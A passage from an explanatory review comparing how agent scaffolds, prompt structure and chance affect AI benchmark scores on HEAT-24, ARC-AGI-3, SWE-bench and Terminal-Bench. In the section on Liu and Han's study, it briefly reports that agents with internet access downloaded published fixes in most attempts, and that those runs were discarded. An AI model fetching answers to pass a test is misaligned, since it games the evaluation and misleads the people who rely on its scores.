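**Discarded context** causes trouble later in a task. An automatic summary is written before it is clear which details will matter, so it can drop a file name or the exact wording of an error. The model must then find the detail again or carry on without it. Cutting at a fixed length is cruder. According to alokrm, a scaffold from the Chinese company DeepSeek prunes any tool output longer than 8,192 characters, and the important line of a test log is often near the end. Freehand avoids blind cuts, but its model can also delete the wrong thing, and the editing uses tokens.

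A required output format can reduce a score even when the model has solved the problem. For example, a program that expects only a data record will reject a correct record if a sentence of explanation precedes it. The format may also lead to worse answers if the model attends to it at the expense of the content. Both failures lower the score, so a table of scores doesn't show which one occurred.

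**Instructions can displace built-in reasoning.** A model that learned to work through problems in training may have a better procedure than the one a developer writes down. If the prompt demands six named stages, the model may focus on filling them in instead of using its own procedure. This mechanism is the closest match to the view that fixed structure holds strong models back. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because longer instructions usually add format requirements too. Two experiments with large performance losses show how hard these mechanisms are to tell apart.

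### Wordier instructions in HEAT-24

Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested the common assumption that stronger models need less structure. Cho's benchmark, HEAT-24, has 24 small tasks on a set of 12 files, such as changing a setting, fixing a bug or reading a file and returning a value in JSON, a strict data format. The prompt contained the full text of all 12 files, so the models needed no tools, and Cho varied only the instructions:

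- The light version stated a role and the task in two lines.
- The balanced version added four steps (plan, execute, check, respond) and a list of the files the model could use.
- The strict version had six stages, explicit criteria for success and a procedure for verifying the work.

Six models tried every task once under each version, which makes 432 runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

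| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with extended reasoning | 87.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemma4:e2B (2 billion parameters) | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5:2B (2 billion parameters) | 0.0 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.7 | 4.2 | 20.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 23 out of 24 tasks to 14 under the balanced instructions (a drop of 38 pp) and to 16 under the strict ones (29 pp). The larger drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even with one run per task (p ≈ 0.004 by Fisher's exact test).

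All 18 of Gemini's failures under the longer instructions were format violations. It still solved every task in the two categories that involved editing a file or repairing malformed content. On the four tasks that required reading files and returning JSON, its score fell from 100% under the light instructions to zero under the strict ones. Cho suggests that instructions about stages lead the model to describe its progress in prose when it should return only the data.

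On this evidence, the longer instructions made less of Gemini's output usable, but there is little sign that they made it worse at solving the tasks. Unusable output is still a failure when it goes straight into another program, but it is easy to fix. Cho recommends stating the format separately, just before the model answers, or extracting the data from the surrounding text afterwards. Developers can do either without removing the workflow.

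The other models show no simple pattern. Gemma4:e2B solved 22 tasks under every version, despite its small size. Qwen3.5:2B, with about as many parameters, solved none under the light version, 14 under the balanced version and one under the strict version. It often changed the wrong file under the light version, and the balanced version's list of permitted files probably helped. The strict version had such a list too, so Cho attributes the low score there to more instructions than the model could follow.

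Cho concludes that a model's type matters, since the reasoning model, Qwen3.5-122B, did best with strict instructions. That result is fragile because the model solved 22 tasks under the strict version and 21 under the light one. But it also answered faster under the strict version, averaging 23 seconds compared with 35, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that detailed instructions always interfere with built-in reasoning.

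HEAT-24 is also a limited test of the claim about the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025 and is far weaker than the models Freehand won with. Cho varied only the prompt, so the experiment did not test the effects of time limits, tool sets or memory.

### The losses in Select-then-Solve

Zhou and colleagues' main example of harm is that GPT-5 lost 15 percentage points on HumanEval with chain-of-thought prompting. Their full results include much larger losses. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved under each structure for some of the most striking cases.

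| Model and benchmark | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Tool-use loop | Plan-then-execute | Reflection | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, HumanEval | 85 | 70 | 86 | 35 | 85 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HumanEval | 73 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MATH500 | 82 | 76 | 12 | 25 | 15 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, AIME | 40 | 53 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 27 |
| Qwen3-Max, MMLU | 83 | 53 | 66 | 68 | 10 | 80 |

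Zhou and colleagues say GPT-5's score dropped on HumanEval because step-by-step reasoning degrades code quality. Several of their other results count against this. The prompt for the tool-use loop also tells the model to think before each step, and GPT-5 scored 86% with it. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of the other three models on the same tasks, Gemini's by 26 pp. It lowered GPT-5's scores by only 2 pp on MATH500 and 3 pp on AIME, where interfering with built-in reasoning should do at least as much harm as it does when the model writes short functions.

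A problem with the answer format would fit the scores better. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, the model has to show its reasoning and then put the final answer in a box, a convention meant for short mathematical results. A Python function takes several lines, and the grading program has to find it among paragraphs of explanation. How a model lays out its answer could then greatly affect its score.

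Something similar might also explain the results for plan-then-execute, with which GPT-5 solved 35% of the HumanEval tasks and Gemini solved 98%. It seems unlikely that a plan would restrict GPT-5 so severely and leave Gemini almost perfect. The score of the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, also fell, from 18% to 7%, so the damage did not increase with model strength.

Constrained reasoning seems an even less likely explanation for Gemini's collapse in mathematics, where its MATH500 score fell from 82% to 12% with the tool-use loop. The loop does not require a model to use a tool, so Gemini could have solved each problem in its first turn and stopped, which is close to what it did under direct prompting. Gemini also scored 98% on HumanEval and 88% on MMLU with the same loop, so the loop did not cause a general collapse.

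Gemini's scores collapsed on AIME under the same three structures as on MATH500. All three work through several turns of text, and on both benchmarks the grading program looks for a number in the result. Gemini kept most of its MATH500 score with ReCode, which also takes several calls, has the same tools, and ends with a separate call that extracts the answer. The most likely explanation is that Gemini often found the right number but the grading program failed to read it, although runs that ended without a final answer would produce the same pattern.

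Qwen3-Max's result on MMLU is the clearest sign of a fault in the format or the grading. With reflection, it scored 10%. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed or reasoned badly would score about 25%, and it would score as low as 10% by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. Reflection could in principle have led the model to abandon correct answers, but GPT-5 and Gemini scored 85% and 86% with the same structure. Missing or unreadable option letters are a more plausible explanation.

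The results on Natural Questions better support the view that structure holds strong models back. With each of the four structures other than ReCode, GPT-5 fell from 37% under direct prompting to between 26% and 29%, and Gemini fell from 43% to between 29% and 31%. The two weaker models showed no such consistent loss, which fits Luo's argument that structure harms only stronger models. However, only the direct prompt asked for a concise answer, and the grading program compared the words of each answer with a reference, so the structured prompts may have scored lower because their answers were longer.

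Counting the answers that the grading program could not read would show how much of each loss is real. Zhou and colleagues store every task result in its own file, so someone with those files could count them without running the models again. Until then, the collapses are weak evidence that structure damages reasoning, though they are strong evidence that a grading program can miss a correct answer in a scaffold's output.

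### Freehand is also a scaffold

Freehand runs a loop, gives the model a tool and reports back after every turn. Its developers decided in advance that the tool would be a Bash shell and that the model would see its costs. Bash can search files, edit them and run tests, which larger scaffolds often assign to separate tools. Because Freehand's models had tools throughout, the results do not support direct prompting.

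For the same reason, Luo's argument is compatible with much of Zhou and colleagues' evidence. GPT-5 needed a search tool to find out who played the lead in *Wszyscy kochają Romana*, however much freedom it had. The structure that helped it most on GAIA was the tool-use loop, and Freehand is a tool-use loop with fewer restrictions. The two views conflict over what a developer should add to that loop, such as a compulsory plan, a fixed review or a limit on each command.

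Freehand's meter also fills an information gap, since a model cannot reliably tell how much money or time it has used unless the scaffold reports it. The meter gives the model this information and lets it decide what to do, whereas a spending limit would have dealt with the same problem by taking the decision away from the model.

Choosing one general tool over several specialised ones is also a preset, and it does not suit every model or task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared bash alone with a larger set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, using two sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model. The larger set helped the 30-billion-parameter model, which could not reliably write the bash commands it needed. The 120-billion-parameter model could combine several operations in one shell command, and the extra tools tended to hinder it. The results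 also depended on the task. The full set raised success by 23.2% on SWE-bench, but bash alone did 6.7% better on Terminal-Bench, where more of the work takes place in the shell.

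## The view that the scaffold matters as much as the model

With the two Nemotron models, the better set of tools depended on both the model and the task. A third group of researchers treats that dependence as the main finding. They think the choice of scaffold affects an agent's results about as much as the choice of model, and that a scaffold that suits one model may hinder another. They do not favour more or less structure in general. One model may need an extra tool and another fewer restrictions, so Zhou's and Luo's views could each be right about particular cases.

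Gundlach, Brown and colleagues write that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold someone is running as which model. The start-up investor Y Combinator went further in September 2026, holding a session called "Why the Harness Matters More Than the Model", according to Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026), a Chinese account of the event.

### A regression on 18 models

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard suits this question because its operators usually run each model in more than one scaffold. On most benchmarks they use a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark, and they record accuracy and cost for both. Gundlach and colleagues took the results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and estimated how much of the variation in performance came from the models and how much from the scaffolds:

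1. They converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale, where each extra point is harder to gain. Going from 94% to 95% adds 0.19 to the logit, while going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts the logit from the logarithm of the cost and from the benchmark. Its adjusted R² was 0.519, which means that cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation, after a penalty for the number of terms.
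3. They fitted the regression again with a term for each model, and then with a term for each scaffold instead, and compared how much the adjusted R² rose.

The full equation is:

logit(p) = a + b · ln(cost) + benchmark + (model or scaffold) + error

The scaffold terms raised the adjusted R² more than the model terms did. Gundlach and colleagues got similar results whichever set they added first. They had to include the benchmark before either set because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, and an easy benchmark would otherwise have made the scaffold used on it look good.

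The method still gives scaffolds an advantage. A scaffold used on only one benchmark has a term fitted to that benchmark, while each model has a single term for all benchmarks. A model that codes very well but browses the web badly therefore looks average. Controlling for cost also removes some of the difference between models, since better models tend to cost more. The result therefore applies to performance at a given price and does not establish that scaffolds matter more for accuracy when cost is no concern. All 18 models were also frontier models, and including weaker ones would probably have increased the share of variation attributed to the model.

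The scaffolds differed most in cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research from its code, a specialist scaffold sometimes matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year. By that estimate, a hundredfold difference in price equals roughly two years of model progress.

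In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues made a similar conversion for techniques that developers apply after training. They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without it. According to a summary by Gundlach and colleagues, some techniques had gains of 10 to 100 times. LATS, a scaffold in which the model explores several sequences of actions and returns to the most promising, had a gain of about 10 times. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate models with built-in reasoning.

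Most specialist scaffolds on the leaderboard improved accuracy, although some did so only by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to Hugging Face's Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others. Pairs of models kept the same order after the switch only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

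Gundlach and colleagues caution that all these gains are relative to the general-purpose scaffold, which already has tools. They also lack the data to separate the effects of prompts, tools, memory and reasoning steps, so their result does not show that reasoning structure matters as much as the model.

They add that developers may have overfitted specialist scaffolds, tuning them so closely to one benchmark that they would not work elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 provides an extreme case. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a game environment for which researchers had built a scaffold by hand, and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

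### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 also provides the best-known example of a scaffold changing a strong model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. The adapted setup cost a third less. The later GPT-6.2 reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

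These percentages are not shares of tasks solved. They compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, and a model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapted | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
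|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences among the adapted setup's scores mean little. The differences between the two setups are far larger.

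The two setups differ in what information the model retains. The standard setup gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises older parts of a long conversation.

OpenAI had argued for both features in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold at that time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a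 sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later runs with GPT-6 Astra supported it.

The adapted setup mostly removes an obstacle. It does not prescribe a plan or a review, and it adds no tools and no information about the games. Compaction is a preset, because the scaffold decides when to summarise, but the alternative in July was to delete old messages. The improvement is therefore good evidence that scaffolds matter, but not that structured reasoning helps. It fits more closely with Luo's point that discarding context can do harm.

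But preserved reasoning may not explain the whole improvement. With reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapted setup raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. A fuller record of the game probably helped too.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup in its reply to OpenAI. ARC Prize argued that fair comparisons need the same approach for every developer's models, without special settings. It now publishes scores from both setups and labels them separately.

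Comparing models that were run in different scaffolds can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapted setup and Sol's from the standard one. In the standard setup, Astra scored 55 percentage points higher than Sol. Moving Astra to the adapted setup at the same reasoning effort added 36 points, so the better model made a larger difference than the better scaffold on this benchmark.

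Huxiu reports an even larger gap between models. In a scaffold called Prime Agent, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% on the public games, while OpenAI's Terra scored 25.7%.

Some scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 do prescribe a method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, compared with 38.3% when OpenAI only improved its memory. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. That raises the average but is unlikely to explain a 57-point difference.

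For Sol, a prescribed method and the ability to run code seem to have added much more than memory did. GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% without either. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a different scaffold, which let it run code, the model wrote simulators, search programs and planners for each game. Schema's developers had to prescribe much the same approach for earlier models.

### Gaps between scaffolds and gaps between models

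Software benchmarks allow a more direct comparison of scaffolds and models. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected results from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Scores differed by 19.4 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds running the same model, and by 22.8 points between the best and worst Claude models in the same scaffold.

These two figures are close, but neither comes from a controlled experiment. Teams run their own agents and submit the results, so two entries that name the same model can also differ in reasoning effort, time limits, attempts per task and how much the team tuned its scaffold to the benchmark. Comparing the best and worst entries also exaggerates the gap, because chance helps put them at the extremes, and the gap tends to grow with the number of entries.

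Hu and colleagues found smaller gaps when they ran the agents themselves, with the same tasks and limits for each scaffold. On a sample of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 34.3% with OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent, and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. The scaffold mattered more on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
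|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Replacing mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code added 9.5 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Replacing one model with the other changed the score by at most 2.3 points. A developer choosing between these two models would gain more by choosing the right scaffold, but only because the models are about equally good at this task.

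*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) reports another controlled test with a spread as wide as the leaderboard's. In Harness-Bench, one model's scores on the same 106 tasks ranged from 52.4 to 76.2 across several scaffolds.

*Finding the Right Fit* provides the fairest test of whether scaffolds matter as much as models, because it reports results for every combination of five models and four scaffolds on three benchmarks. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5. The scaffolds were OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen. For each benchmark, the next table, calculated from the published scores, shows the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold, averaged over the five models, and the gap between the best and worst model in a scaffold, averaged over the four scaffolds.

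| Benchmark | Gap between scaffolds, same model | Gap between models, same scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general work in a terminal) | 9.3 points | 10.7 points |
| ALE-CLI (professional workflows) | 10.1 points | 10.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | 14.6 points | 49.2 points |

On TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model mattered more than three times as much as the scaffold, mainly because Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved few of the tasks in any scaffold. Without those two models, the gaps are 16.4 points between scaffolds and 19.0 points between models.

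So the view holds for models of similar ability, which developers often have to choose between, but it fails when one model cannot do most of the tasks. Each gap also includes some run-to-run variation, since *Finding the Right Fit* counts only one run per task.

The study also found large differences in cost, though far less than a factor of 100. GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks at $4.66 per task when run in Pi, and 52.4% at $19.94 per task when run in DeepSeek Harness.

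### Why a scaffold suits one model and not another

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra responded very differently to the same scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| Pi | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2 | 55.6 |

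Claude led GPT by five tasks out of 63 in OpenHands, which could be chance. But moving from OpenHands to Pi lowered Claude's score by 27 points and raised GPT's by 11, and a 38-point swing between the two models is unlikely to be chance.

Judging from individual runs, much depends on whether a scaffold reports errors in a form the model can use. Pi has no default time limit for commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent until the whole task runs out of time. GPT-6 Astra protected itself by setting its own limit on more than half of its commands in Pi, but other models did this less reliably. In one Pi run, Kimi K3 started an image editor in a way that left the program waiting for input forever, and the run failed at the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the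 cause, checked the image and passed.

The opposite happened in Alfred and Bob's test, where a 20-second limit stopped a command that was working. A time limit helps if a command has hung but does harm if the command is only slow. A model that sets sensible limits itself does not need the scaffold to set them.

In OpenHands, Kimi also often tried to edit a file without including the new content. OpenHands ends a run when an agent repeats the same failing action several times, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs for this error. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, and its scores on all three benchmarks were highest there.

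Models probably acquire many of these habits in training, when they practise tasks inside a particular scaffold. A model can then rely on that scaffold's tools, error messages and memory management. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their private reasoning preserved and long conversations summarised. The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup removed both conditions. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may gain from training Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to fit Claude. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but the leaderboard data cannot show that training was the reason.

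More direct evidence comes from Polar, a system that Binfeng Xu and colleagues published in 2026. Polar trains a model inside an existing scaffold without changing the scaffold. It intercepts the scaffold's calls to the model and uses them to reconstruct what the model did at each step. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that the same model gained 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 22.6 points from training in OpenAI's Codex. The model probably already knew how to work in Qwen Code and still had to learn how to work in Codex. If so, comparing the two scaffolds before this training would have measured the model's familiarity with each one as well as the quality of their designs.

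Training a model in a very simple scaffold can also leave it poorly prepared for other scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a 2026 study by Kyungmin Kim and colleagues in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed. Agents trained with the scaffold's design in mind improved in both familiar and unfamiliar settings.

However, a familiar scaffold does not always produce the best result. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points lower with Claude Code than with OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with Pi, which has only four tools, than with Codex on all three benchmarks.

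## The view that most scaffold differences are cost and chance

A fourth group of researchers thinks that chance explains most of the published gaps between working scaffolds, and that switching scaffolds mainly changes how much a developer pays. On Terminal-Bench 4, for example, the 7.9-point gap between Claude Code and OpenHands is five tasks out of 63. An agent can gain or lose that many tasks when rerun unchanged.

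Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han of Shandong University make the main case for this view in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, published in October 2026. They conclude that the choice of scaffold mostly affects token use. They ran seven models through three scaffolds and repeated some runs of every model unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as repeating a run did, but the cost sometimes differed between scaffolds by a factor of three or four. A developer who accepted this view would choose a scaffold by cost and seek accuracy from a better model.

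### Why an unchanged agent changes its score

Each decision an agent makes depends on everything already in its context, so if it words one search differently, it may read a different file next and write a different fix. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that serves a model rounds numbers and groups requests differently from one run to the next.

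How far chance can move a comparison depends on the number of tasks and on how many of them flip, which means that they pass in one run and fail in the other. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, a typical rerun flipped 13%. Suppose that a rerun flips 13 tasks out of 100. If nothing has changed, each of the 13 is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so the net change behaves like the gap between heads and tails in 13 coin tosses. Its standard deviation is √13, or about 3.6 tasks. Roughly 95% of results fall within twice that distance of zero, so chance alone spreads the difference by about 7 pp either way. With 500 tasks, 65 flip, the standard deviation is about 8 tasks, and the spread shrinks to about 3 pp either way. For a flip rate f and n tasks:

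chance range ≈ ±1.96 × √(f / n)

The range shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks only halves it. Narrowing it to 1 pp either way would take about 5,000 tasks, or 500 tasks run ten times in each scaffold. On the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, the same flip rate gives a range of about 9 pp either way. The gap between Claude Code and OpenHands is within that range, but Claude Opus 5 scored 27 pp lower in Pi than in OpenHands, which is far outside it.

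### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should run both scaffolds on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. If each scaffold had its own random sample of 100 tasks and solved half of them, chance could shift the difference by about 14 percentage points either way, because one sample might be easier than the other. Using the same tasks removes that source of error, so the difference depends only on the tasks that one scaffold solves and the other fails.

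Scaffold comparisons can change when the runs are repeated. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 445 tasks in each of three scaffolds. In the first run, the scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correcting for the three pairwise comparisons. The second run alone would have suggested a scaffold effect, but over both runs together the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

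The scaffolds also need equal token budgets, but a tight budget changes what the comparison measures. Liu and Han rescored the first DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run as if every attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens had failed. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent had all scored about 83% without the limit, but rescoring lowered their results to 53.5%, 49.2% and 33.7%, creating a 20-point gap. An agent that knew about the limit might have finished sooner, which would have made the gap smaller. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same 8 million tokens in Claude Code and in METR's own simple tool-use loop, then quadrupled the limit for Claude Code in case that scaffold needed more, but the result barely changed.

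Finally, a difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. Arjmandi found that Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate was 1.25 pp lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in a neutral one (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5 pp), so either scaffold could be much better. To show that two scaffolds perform about equally, a researcher has to set an equivalence margin (the largest difference that would be too small to matter) and check that the whole interval falls within it.

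Liu and Han used 90% intervals and a margin of 5 points. With one of the Qwen models, Claude Code scored 1.8 points below mini-SWE-agent. The interval ran from −4.7 to +1.1, which is within the margin, so the two scaffolds passed the test. Liu and Han first set the margin at 10 points and tightened it after running the tasks. Researchers should normally fix a margin in advance, but this change made the test harder to pass.

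### Seven models in three scaffolds

Liu and Han compared Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode as their developers ship them. They divided SWE-bench Verified into 45 hard tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and 447 others, 445 of which they could grade. They ran all seven models on the hard tasks and four of them on the larger set too.

The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

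The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved. Each number is one complete run.

| Model, strongest first | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
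| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

No scaffold leads consistently. Each comes first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds differ by at most 1.5 points. A gap can also vanish between runs. HY4-Preview solved five more tasks with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode in its first run, but solved 24 with every scaffold in its second.

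On these tasks, switching scaffolds flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as a rerun, while switching models flipped 26%. No scaffold reliably won particular tasks either. Liu and Han found 12 cases in which only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful scaffold changed in the other seven. The files that agents edited also overlapped about as much after a change of scaffold as after a rerun.

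Equal flip rates do not prove that two scaffolds are equally good, because the direction of the flips matters. If a switch flips 13% of tasks and every flip is a loss, the score falls by 13 points. The larger task set gives stronger evidence, because there Liu and Han could put limits on the score differences. They compared three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models, and in eight of the 12 comparisons the interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. For the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, averaged over the four models, the interval excluded anything above 2 points. These two scaffolds send the most and the least fixed text with each call, so the extra text had little effect on the average score.

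With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han also found no scaffold effect on spreadsheet editing or data analysis. On the data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Where the scaffold did change the score

Two results, both involving OpenCode, do not fit the general pattern. On the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% with OpenCode, 78.2% with Claude Code and 79.3% with mini-SWE-agent. That deficit of 8 to 9 points is larger than chance should produce on 445 tasks.

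The likely cause is OpenCode's preset limit of 32,000 tokens per response, which Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached while it was still reasoning. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue, so 34 attempts ended there, and 33 of them failed. In most of those, the model had not yet changed any files. Claude Code also cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit.

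Liu and Han tested two remedies on the affected tasks. A higher limit raised the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's instruction to continue raised the average success rate from 58.5% to 63.4% (p = 0.29). Both results are in the expected direction, but neither is strong enough to establish the cause.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led by 14 points on the hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), solving 27 in each run while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This was the largest difference among Liu and Han's 21 comparisons of this kind, so it likely overstates the true effect. On the larger task set, OpenCode's lead with the same model was under 2 points. Still, OpenCode led on the hard tasks in both runs, and the differences involving OpenCode varied more across models than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013 and 0.019, without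 correction for multiple tests).

A third exception concerns built-in reasoning. When Liu and Han turned it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode, gains too small to distinguish from chance. The model also took more steps without reasoning in those two scaffolds, so it may have compensated by trying more things. The comparison covered 45 tasks, with two runs each with reasoning on and off, so it is only weak evidence that a larger scaffold can substitute for reasoning.

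These exceptions support part of the previous view, that a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it. They also make averages less useful to developers, because an average effect near zero across many models doesn't mean the effect is near zero for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode.

### Where the extra tokens go

Cost differences also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per task as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts, compared with OpenCode's 36, which is not a detectable gain. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the difference was 3%.

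Three things determine the bill:

- the fixed text sent with every call, which Liu and Han put at about 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent
- the amount of history that the scaffold keeps and sends again
- the number of steps that the model takes

A small scaffold can still be expensive to run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step added to a history that every later call had to include, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though it had the least fixed text.

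Newer versions of a scaffold can also cost more without scoring higher. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 releases of one coding scaffold with the same model. The success rate fluctuated around 30.5% with no significant trend, while token use rose. Liu and Han tested a year-old release of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. It solved 34 of the hard tasks at less than half the cost of the current release, which solved 35 or 36. Much of the saving came from the older release not turning on extended reasoning by default.

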